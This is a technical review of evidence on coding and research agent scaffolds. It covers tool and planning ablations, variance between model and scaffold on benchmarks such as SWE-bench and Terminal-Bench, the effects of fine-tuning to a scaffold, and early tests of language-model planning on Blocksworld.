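| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
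|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66 percent of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way. The largest model did slightly better with the shell alone, and its costs fell by about half on SWE-bench Verified and 30 percent on Terminal-Bench. It wrote more code at a time, with its largest edit in a typical SWE-bench task growing from 18 lines to 54, and it returned less often to files it had already edited.

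Mistral's results show that general ability isn't the only factor. With all the tools, Mistral scored about as well as the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified, but its score fell 23 points without them. In about a third of its shell-only runs there, it never edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, where it already used the shell for most actions, its score rose almost 7 points without the tools, though that difference wasn't significant.

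Removing the tools also removed other help, including automatic checks for coding errors after each edit. The experiment therefore compares two whole setups and can't isolate the effect of having more tools.

Tool choice seems to matter less for the success of strong closed models. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent attempted 100 software issues and 93 computing tasks with its normal tools, with a shell plus file-reading tools, and with a single tool for running code. They ran every combination three times.

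Success rates differed by less than three points within each pairing of agent and task type, but costs differed more. The single tool cost 25 percent less than the cheaper alternative for Claude Code on the computing tasks, and 20 percent less for Codex on the software issues. In the other two pairings, the cost difference wasn't significant. Claude Code may even have cost more on the software issues, because it had to write a script for every edit.

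### Five parts in 32 combinations

Removing one part at a time can miss effects that depend on the other parts. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, therefore tested all 32 combinations of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each part is a block of text in the prompt. The planning block, for example, is an instruction to consider before each action what information is still needed and how best to find it.

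The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA. The agent could take up to four steps and write up to 256 tokens in each. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1.

Over ten repetitions, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five parts averaged 0.177. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2 percent of the time. The agent with tools and planning scored 0.222, which is too close to 0.233 to show that planning hurt.

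To estimate what each part contributes, Liu used Shapley values. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in the score from adding it, over every order in which someone could add the five parts:

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (4 − |*S*|)!/5!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over every set of the other four parts, |*S*| is the number of parts in the set, and *v* is the score. On HotpotQA, tools contributed +0.177 and planning −0.029. Planning's contribution was also negative on GSM8K's math problems, at −0.057. The best combination there was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which solved 43 percent of the problems, compared with 24 percent for all five parts and 22 percent for tools alone.

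The extra parts did less damage to stronger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, most additions to tools raised the score on HotpotQA, although planning still lowered it in six of the eight combinations that already included tools. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu tested eight combinations and reports scores between 0.395 and 0.398, so the added parts made almost no difference. (Liu also mentions a 5 percent drop from adding memory, which doesn't fit in that range.)

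Some effects depended on which parts were combined. In the repeated test with the small model, structured reasoning lowered the tools-only score by 0.018 and reflection lowered it by 0.040. If these losses added up, using both would have lowered the score to 0.175, but the actual score was 0.220. Fan and colleagues removed the plan under only one method of context management and one window size, so they could have missed such effects.

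Several features of the design limit what we can conclude about planning from Liu's results. Only the small model's HotpotQA results come from repeated runs. In a preliminary test with planning and tools, the best order of the blocks scored 62 percent higher than the worst. The tools block contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it were bound to score badly, which exaggerates the value of tools. A task of four short steps also leaves little to plan, and the text of a plan uses up part of a small allowance, so the study is better evidence about crowded prompts than about long coding tasks.

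### One agent, two phases or a team of three

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining what they contain. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five closed models on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, with its single loop, is the baseline.
- **Plan-then-execute** allows no tools until the model has written its plan.
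- **Planner-actor-rater** gives the same model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, after which the planner revises the list.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions, leaving out attempts that ended in a technical error.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-then-execute | Planner-actor-rater |
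|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 25.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 82.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 86.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 77.9 |

The large gains over ReAct don't isolate the effect of planning, because the ReAct agent used a web browser instead of the search tool the other agents had, and it lacked their text editor.

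Technical errors add more uncertainty, because they ended about a fifth of Opus's attempts with the two planning scaffolds on these questions. With Opus, the team leads ReAct by 29 points in the table, which leaves out the failed attempts, but by only 14 if they count as wrong answers. Leaving them out is fair only if the errors didn't fall mostly on difficult questions.

Comparing plan-then-execute with the team is safer because both had the same tools. Haiku, the weakest model, did about half as well with plan-then-execute as with the team, and the gap was similar on the easier questions. Gemini did 11 points better with plan-then-execute than with the team, and the other three models scored within five points either way. Fan and colleagues' weakest model gained the most from a plan, but it could revise its plan on any turn, while Haiku had to follow one written before any search. Part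 of Haiku's loss may also come from badly formatted answers, since the team's prompts included more detailed formatting rules and the rater checked the format.

In predictions published before the experiment, Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. The results didn't support this on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models once attempts with the main technical error were excluded. Starace also expected plan-then-execute to do best on questions with attached documents. The results didn't support this either, but only 16 questions had such attachments.

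The models also ran without their reasoning modes. The planning call may have partly made up for the missing chain of thought, so it could help less in ordinary use.

### Evidence on the strongest models

None of these experiments removed a stored plan from one of the strongest closed models. The nearest test is in *EdgeBench* (2026), whose tasks had a 12-hour limit. In one version of the scaffold, the agent wrote down a goal at the start and marked it complete only after checking the result. This raised GPT-5.4's average score from 26.1 to 31.8, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. A Ralph loop added 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.5. The smaller differences could easily be chance, since each task had at most three runs and the gains varied between tasks.

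Some companies have removed parts that their agents used to need. Amp's *TODOs Are Done* reports that the company removed its coding agent's to-do list because Claude Opus 4.5 kept track of its work without one. The post adds that the agent became faster because it no longer used time and tokens to write the list. A later post, *opus 4.7*, reports that Amp removed two search tools because the newer model could search well enough through the shell. Both posts are a vendor's reports about its own product, and the first includes no success rates or measured times.

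Amp's explanation and Fan and colleagues' finding that a plan made strong models cheaper to run can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Writing a list always takes computation, but in Fan and colleagues' experiment the models made up for it by doing fewer repeated checks. A model that already stops at the right time would use the extra computation without that saving. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which planning is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs the computation and the instability caused by replanning too often.

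According to Anthropic's *seeing like an agent*, early models in Claude Code forgot what they had to do even with a to-do list, so the developers added a reminder every five turns. Later models stuck to the list when they should have changed it. Anthropic then replaced the to-do tool, which reminded the model what to do, with a task tool, partly so that several subagents could coordinate their work. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80 percent, and that adding examples to the prompt is no longer good practice for models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

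Strong models can still benefit from added parts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3 to 61.6 percent when the model could write code to filter tool results before they entered its context. This is another vendor's report, but it includes a measured result, and the gain is larger than any that Fan and colleagues found from a stored plan.

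The results on open models are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect in closed models, but not to the point at which it disappears. Fan and colleagues warn that size is an imperfect measure of ability and advise developers to test each new model. They studied only coding tasks, most of which took a strong model fewer than a hundred turns. A stored plan could matter more in longer runs, although GPT-5.5's small gain over 12 hours gives little support for that.

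Some open-source projects save agents' plans as files alongside their code, so people can read and revise them. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined such plans and found that they most often cover the steps to take, the files to change and the tests to run. Whether the plans lead to better results is still unknown. The study proposes comparing code changes with and without a plan file by how quickly developers accept them and how often they later undo them.

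## How much of an agent's ability comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

Ablations measure only what one part of a scaffold adds. Measuring how much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold as a whole requires comparing the same model in different scaffolds and different models in the same scaffold.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists SWE-bench Verified scores for several models in more than one scaffold. It compares each developer's own scaffold with mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a shell.

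| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

The gap is smaller for the stronger models, which fits the idea that they need less help from the scaffold. But the developers reported the scores for their own scaffolds, so settings other than the scaffold may also differ.

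Other results vary far more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, including nine scaffolds that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 168 of the 500 tasks in the lowest-scoring scaffold and 317 in the highest, a gap of almost 30 percentage points. The top thirty submissions are within 8.8 points of each other. Some of the 30-point gap may come from chance or unrecorded changes, because the company EPAM submitted the same model in nominally the same scaffold three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

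The best scaffold also depends on the model. EPAM's scaffold beat Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of steps, when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lost to it when both used GPT-4o.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of three open models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 software tasks. The table gives the percentage of all tasks solved, followed by the number solved out of the 51 hardest.

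| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The scaffold barely affected the success rates of the two stronger models, but those rates were so close to 100 percent that there was little room for a difference. It mattered more for Inkling, the weakest of the three. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent (2.6 million) as in Pi (1.3 million).

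*SWE-EVO* (2025) reports a similar pattern on much harder tasks, where scores are too low for a ceiling effect. GPT-5.4 solved 25 percent of them in both OpenHands and SWE-agent, while two GLM models did much better in SWE-agent than in OpenHands.

### Dividing the variation between model and scaffold

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of test takers from the difficulty of questions. In this version, an agent's ability has three parts:

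log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

The pair term covers whatever the model and scaffold don't explain separately, such as a scaffold that suits one model. Bulut fitted the equation to public results and calculated how much of the variation in ability each term accounts for.

| Results included | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
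| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The top row is the least reliable, because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-benchVerified appear in only one scaffold. If a company runs its model only in its own scaffold, a high score could come from the model or the scaffold. The overlapping runs include only models with at least two scaffolds and scaffolds with at least two models. SWE-bench Verified has few such runs, so the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The Terminal-Bench estimate is less uncertain.

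These percentages can make scaffolds seem less important than they are, because variance is based on squared differences. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation is √2.40 ≈ 1.55 for models and √0.22 ≈ 0.47 for scaffolds, a ratio of about 3 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for the variances. On a task that an average agent solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better would raise the success rate to about 82 percent, and a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62 percent.

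The shares also depend on which models are compared. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years, and their success rates range from 0.4 to 79.2 percent. This year's best models differ less from each other, so the scaffold would probably account for a larger share in a comparison limited to them.

Even so, averaging a model's other runs predicted a new result almost as well as Bulut's equation did. For Terminal-Bench runs whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere in the data, the equation's predicted success rate was off by 4.1 points on average, and the model's average was off by 4.9. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation was no more accurate.

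In Liu, Liu and colleagues' results, the scaffold seems to matter more than the model. The typical range in scores was 15.6 points across scaffolds with the same model and 12.0 points across models in the same scaffold. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest results and tends to grow with the number of entries, so it is a weaker measure than Bulut's. Neither study can establish cause, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together and tune one to the other.

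### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Scaffolds change quickly, and when an agent seems to get worse after an update, users usually blame the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the scaffold's role by keeping the model fixed. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, twice on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 runs in all. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that it couldn't change.

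The success rate did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early versions beat later ones. Meanwhile, token and tool-call use nearly doubled. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks but cost more. Declines most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. The project's automated checks caught none of the declines that the researchers documented, because those checks test the code and not how well the agent works.

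With 50 tasks, a small improvement could easily go unnoticed, but a large and steady one should have appeared. The ten-minute limit per task may also have penalized releases that worked for longer. Some of the development was aimed at security and support for extensions, among other things, which wouldn't raise a bug-fixing score.

### Adding scaffold layers one at a time

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested much larger differences between scaffolds, using agents that build machine learning models. Scaffolds for these agents have become elaborate, with search trees, special memory systems and teams of agents. The researchers added such layers one at a time while keeping the model, hardware and time limit fixed.

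The main benchmark was MLE-bench, which takes its tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle. An agent trains a model and submits the model's predictions. The agent wins a medal if those predictions would have earned one against the human competitors. Most experiments used GLM 5.2, an open model, with one A100 graphics processor.

Access to files and a shell made the largest difference. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and data, then wrote a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the scaffold sent back the error. With file and shell access, the model could look through the data, run code and fix problems as it went. When each version had six hours, this access greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 and also helped the smaller Gemma 4. DeepSeek V4 gained more than its preview version had, which suggests that training in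 tool use matters.

The researchers next gave the scaffold 24 hours and let it start a series of these sessions. They compared four ways of choosing what to work on next:

- continue from the latest solution
- continue from the best solution so far
- balance good solutions against ones the agent has explored less
- start from scratch every time

The choice made little difference. The largest gap was between the last two, where the balanced search ranked 2.7 percentile points higher against human competitors. The 95 percent interval ran from −1.4 to 6.6, so the gap could be due to chance.

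Malena, an agent that ran as a single session, won medals more often than any of the four search methods. It worked for the full 24 hours and decided for itself what to try, while the scaffold only told it to continue whenever it stopped. Its advantage in medals was statistically significant, though small against some of the methods. Its average percentile was indistinguishable from those of the two better search methods.

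Malena was also better at choosing which result to submit. An agent can't see the hidden test score, so it must rely on its own measurements. Malena's submissions ranked 1.9 percentile points below the best ones available, compared with 6.8 points when starting from scratch each time. The researchers think this is because a single session keeps measuring its solutions in the same way.

They then added other agents. The table gives the percentage of medals on 14 competitions, both for the submission the agents chose and for the best one they produced.

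| Version | Chosen submission | Best submission |
|---|---|---|
| Malena alone | 55.7 | 60.4 |
| With delegation to subagents | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Three copies in parallel | 52.4 | 60.7 |
| Three copies that exchange messages | 33.3 | 53.0 |

None of these additions helped significantly, and messaging probably hurt. The agents with messaging still produced medal-winning work in 53 percent of cases but often submitted something worse. The three copies shared one machine, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that have their own hardware.

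Finally, the researchers compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 competitions. GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5 percent of them with Malena and 47.1 percent with the best of the other scaffolds. No published scaffold did significantly better than Malena with any of the strong models. On NatureBench, a newer set of scientific research tasks, GLM 5.2 beat the best published result on 21.7 percent of tasks with Malena and 17.5 percent with AiScientist, a scaffold with several agents. With Kimi K3, the two scaffolds were almost equal, at 26.7 and 27.1 percent.

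The extra layers may have added so little because Malena already did the kind of search that the published scaffolds impose. In the recorded runs, it usually built one complete program and kept improving it, reusing its code and partly trained models. It tried unusual techniques throughout and concentrated more on combining models toward the end.

With Gemma 4 31B, the smaller model, a scaffold called MLEvolve did better on average than Malena, though the difference could be chance. Malena also cost more, because it sent its whole history back to the model on every turn. With GLM 5.2, the model cost $12.12 per run in Malena and $1.95 in AiScientist. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours costs another $24 to $85 with either scaffold, so the total is only roughly 12 to 39 percent higher with Malena.

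Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. MLE-bench has faulty tasks, some of which they repaired, and models may have seen its public competitions in training. Some confidence intervals are too wide to establish the size of an effect. They tested only simple forms of coordination between agents. They may also have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others, although they fixed bugs in the other agents too.

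The study is good evidence against elaborate search and coordination, but it doesn't show that strong models don't need a scaffold. File and shell access, the most useful thing the researchers added, is part of the scaffold. Malena also had tools for running jobs in the background and checking the remaining time.

### A scaffold that an agent improved

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that the scaffold matters. *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites it to support the claim that tools and memory are important.

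Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 throughout and began with a scaffold whose only tool was a shell. In each round, the agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 several times. A second agent searched the records of these attempts for causes of failure. A third then edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the program undid edits that hadn't worked.

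After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. Codex scored 71.9 percent in the same comparison. (*Harness Engineering* mistakenly gives that figure as the evolved scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified.)

To find out which changes mattered, Lin and colleagues added each evolved part separately to the original scaffold.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
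| Original scaffold | 69.7% |
| Evolved memory only | 75.3% |
| Evolved tools only | 73.0% |
| Evolved middleware only | 71.9% |
| Evolved system prompt only | 67.4% |
| All evolved parts | 77.0% |

The memory held twelve lessons about situations where the agent tended to go wrong. The shell tool grew into a 1,364-line program that also flagged relevant requirements in nearby files. The three useful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when added separately, but only 7.3 when combined with each other and the new prompt. This was partly because several of them made the agent repeat the same checks.

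These gains may not carry over well to other tasks. The researchers selected the best of the ten rounds using the same 89 tasks that had guided the edits, so some of the improvement could be specific to those tasks or due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved scaffold used 12 percent fewer tokens than the original but solved only two more tasks (75.6 percent versus 75.2 percent).

The evolved scaffold also helped other models on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 5.1. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 at reasoning settings other than the one used during the ten rounds. These tests used the same tasks, so they don't show whether the scaffold helps on different problems.

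A very weak model may be unable to use such improvements. *HarnessX* (2026) describes another system that edits its own scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the most useful kinds of edits fixed 39 to 48 percent of their target tasks for strong models, but only about 5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. A scaffold therefore seems to help most when the model can follow its guidance but doesn't yet do the same things unprompted.

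### How training moves planning into the model

Developers can use fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, to teach a model a scaffold's planning routine. They run a capable model in a scaffold that requires a plan, record every turn, and keep only the runs that solved the task. They then train another model to produce the same turns. Afterwards, that model tends to divide up work in the same way even when the prompt doesn't call for a plan.

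The model may also learn habits that suit only that scaffold. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) studied this using software that translates messages between a scaffold and a model. This let them run open models in Claude Code, for instance, without changing its code. They tested four fine-tuned models, and the two base models these came from, in four scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

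| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs in OpenHands, and both do worse in the other scaffolds. Nebius drops 29 points in mini-SWE-agent. Nex-N1 was trained on several formats but still lost much of its ability in two scaffolds. The scores of all four fine-tuned models vary more between scaffolds, in percentage points, than those of their base models.

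However, fine-tuning helped in almost every case. SWE-Lego was the only fine-tuned model that did worse than its base model, and only in OpenCode. It wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so the failure had little to do with planning.

Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that differences in planning caused much of the variation. They first tested how much a plan could help Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code. The model solved 42.8 percent of the tasks without a separate planning step, 48.2 percent when it wrote a plan first, and 57.8 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan. Better planning probably doesn't explain all of the 15-point gain over no separate planning step, because Sonnet could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code and may already have found the bug.

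They then fine-tuned the same model on 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code. They trained one version on only the planning phase and the other on both planning and execution.

| Version | Without a planning step | With its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuned on planning | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuned on planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Both versions improved by 10 or 11 points even without a planning step, so the training had changed how they worked from turn to turn. Only the second version benefited from writing a plan first, presumably because its training examples included carrying out a plan.

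Much of the improvement did not transfer to other scaffolds. When both models wrote their own plans, fine-tuning on planning and execution added 7.6 points in Claude Code, 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent and 2.0 in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues treat the gains in unfamiliar scaffolds as evidence that the model learned a general planning skill, but acknowledge that they didn't fully separate the effect of planning from those of tool formats, context management and seeing successful solutions to similar tasks. Testing a version fine-tuned only on execution would have helped to separate these effects.

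*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports a smaller example of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to calls to Pi's file-editing tool. In the calls Ronacher inspected, the replacement text was correct, but Pi rejected the calls because they didn't match the tool's schema. Older Claude models did not have this problem. In one user's long session, about 20 percent of Opus 4.8's attempts failed.

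Ronacher suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format, and the program silently discards fields it doesn't recognize. A model trained there could add a meaningless field and still get the reward for completing the task. Anthropic hasn't published enough about its training to confirm this. The errors disappeared when Ronacher turned on strict mode, which prevents the model from writing fields outside the schema, so changing a scaffold setting was enough to correct a habit that probably came from training.

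### What a benchmark score measures

A model's score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to motorsport. A test bench can measure an engine, while a lap time also depends on the car, the driver and the tires. Both measurements are useful, but a faster lap doesn't prove the engine is better.

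Suppose two models score 62 and 58 percent. If both ran in the same scaffold, you can compare the models in that scaffold, but if each ran in its developer's scaffold, you can only compare two complete products. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating what the test compares, which parts were fixed and which could vary, whether the conclusion covers one set of conditions or several, and which other results are comparable.

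SWE-Bench Pro V2 similarly reports each score for a combination of model, scaffold and reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 has the top score, 99.4 percent, running in Claude Code at a high reasoning setting. Kimi K3 scored 97.5 percent in a different scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so the two scores compare combinations of model and scaffold more than the models themselves.

Using one scaffold for every model makes comparisons fairer, and Bulut found that models' Terminal-Bench scores in the reference scaffold correlated at 0.95 with estimates from other scaffolds. But a shared scaffold can favor a model whose training used similar tools, as the results from DCAS and Pi suggest. Testing each model in at least one other scaffold would help detect this bias.

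Small differences in score mean little. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' data, the top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, and no two adjacent submissions in the top thirty differed by a statistically significant amount.

### Are scaffolds temporary?

Brilliantov and colleagues believe that training is replacing much of what developers used to build by hand. Early scaffolds managed search and debugging because a single model reply couldn't run code or respond to errors. Models can now do both themselves during a long session, and making scaffolds more complicated helps little. This view fits the narrowing gaps between scaffolds and the success of mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code.

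*Harness Engineering* presents scaffolds as a lasting part of the system. It agrees that a minimal scaffold can score about as well as much larger ones, but points out that production systems also have to manage safety, cost and recovery from failures. Companies now sell extensions for scaffolds and give administrators central control over them, and the program Omnigent coordinates scaffolds from eleven different companies. None of the eleven coding agents in the study runs on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, so these scaffolds are mostly code that developers wrote for their own products.

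These views are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the scaffold. Search procedures, reminders and planning instructions are meant to improve the model's decisions, and better training can make them unnecessary. File access, permission checks and stored records connect those decisions to the outside world. A more capable model still needs a program to carry out its commands, and a rule against deleting files is more reliable when separate code enforces it.

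It is harder to say whether lessons about a particular company or project belong in the scaffold or the model. Lin and colleagues consider the scaffold a good place for them, since people can read and correct them there without retraining the model. Developers could also train the model on these lessons, but they would have to repeat the training whenever the project changed or they switched models.

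## Can a language model plan without a scaffold?

Classical planning problems test planning more cleanly than software benchmarks, where an agent can fail for many reasons besides a bad plan. Their descriptions include every relevant fact and rule, nothing happens by chance, and an ordinary program can check whether a plan works. A model can attempt a problem in a single call, without tools or a loop.

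### A planning problem solved by hand

Blocksworld, the standard example, has a table, some blocks and a robot hand that can hold one block. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "A is on B" or "the hand is empty". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. An action *a* is possible in state *s* only if *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

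*γ*(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

This is the prediction function from Nau's account of planning, except that here it is given in the problem. A plan is valid if every action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and a task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. This is the action of taking block `?x` off block `?y`:

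```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The other three actions are picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, and stacking one block on another. Some tests give the same rules in plain English. The prompt in *ARBOR* (2026), for example, defines a block as clear if no block is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

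*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) includes a small solved problem in its prompt, with four blocks labelled A to D here. A starts on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have C on A and B on D.

| Step | Action | Why it is possible | Stacks afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | A is clear and the hand is empty | B on C; D (A in hand) |
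| 2 | Put down A | The hand holds A | B on C; A; D |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | B is clear and the hand is empty | A; C; D (B in hand) |
| 4 | Stack B on D | The hand holds B and D is clear | B on D; A; C |
| 5 | Pick up C | C is clear and the hand is empty | B on D; A (C in hand) |
| 6 | Stack C on A | The hand holds C and A is clear | B on D; C on A |

No shorter plan exists, because A, B and C each have to move and every move takes two actions. In step 2, the hand could legally put A on D instead of on the table, but A would then be in B's way and would have to move again.

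Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, but finding one can be much harder because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. In a block-stacking problem, four blocks have 73 arrangements, five have 501, and ten have about 59 million.

### Early failures

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a benchmark built from problems like this. It began with Blocksworld and Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

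In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and it solved 210. A worked example that tracked the state after every action raised this only to 214. Of 50 people who each tried one of the problems, 39 succeeded.

The researchers then changed the names but kept the rules the same. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block became "attack", unstacking became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". A classical planner works the same way on both versions. GPT-4 solved 1 of the 600 problems with these misleading names and none when the names were random strings.

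### The argument that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned these results into a general argument:

1. Planning requires knowledge of actions and the ability to assemble them into a sequence whose steps don't interfere with each other. Language models have a lot of the knowledge, so they can write a convincing wedding plan, but that doesn't show that anyone could carry it out as written.
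2. A model spends a constant amount of time on each token, however hard the problem is. It therefore can't be doing principled reasoning when it produces the next token.
3. A system that reasoned from the rules would not be affected by new names. The models' scores collapse, so they are probably retrieving approximate versions of plans from their training data.
4. Models can't reliably check plans either, so letting them criticize their own work doesn't help. In a related test on graph coloring, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them, and self-criticism lowered its score because it passed over correct answers.
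5. Reported successes come from tasks whose steps hardly interact, or from people and simulators that correct the model's mistakes.

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves, though they can suggest plans for something else to check. They also attributed much of the enthusiasm for agents such as AutoGPT to people confusing acting with planning.

The constant-time argument holds for a single token, but a model that writes more tokens does more computation in total. Kambhampati and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, replying that a chain of thought changes the original prompt. That is true, but it doesn't show that a model with a chain of thought can't plan.

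The renaming results are good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it did no planning, since a planner can also use familiar words to keep track of a problem. The human volunteers never tried the renamed version, so it's unclear how much worse people would have done. Most of the remaining evidence is about particular models and may not hold for later ones.

### LLM-Modulo

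The alternative that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, LLM-Modulo, is itself a loop:

1. The model suggests a complete plan.
2. Outside programs check it. For a PDDL problem, the main checker is VAL, which simulates the plan and reports any action whose preconditions aren't met.
3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The loop returns a plan only once every correctness checker has accepted it.

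Every plan the loop returns is valid under the checker's rules, however unreliable the model is. But the loop can return a plan only if the model eventually generates a valid one.

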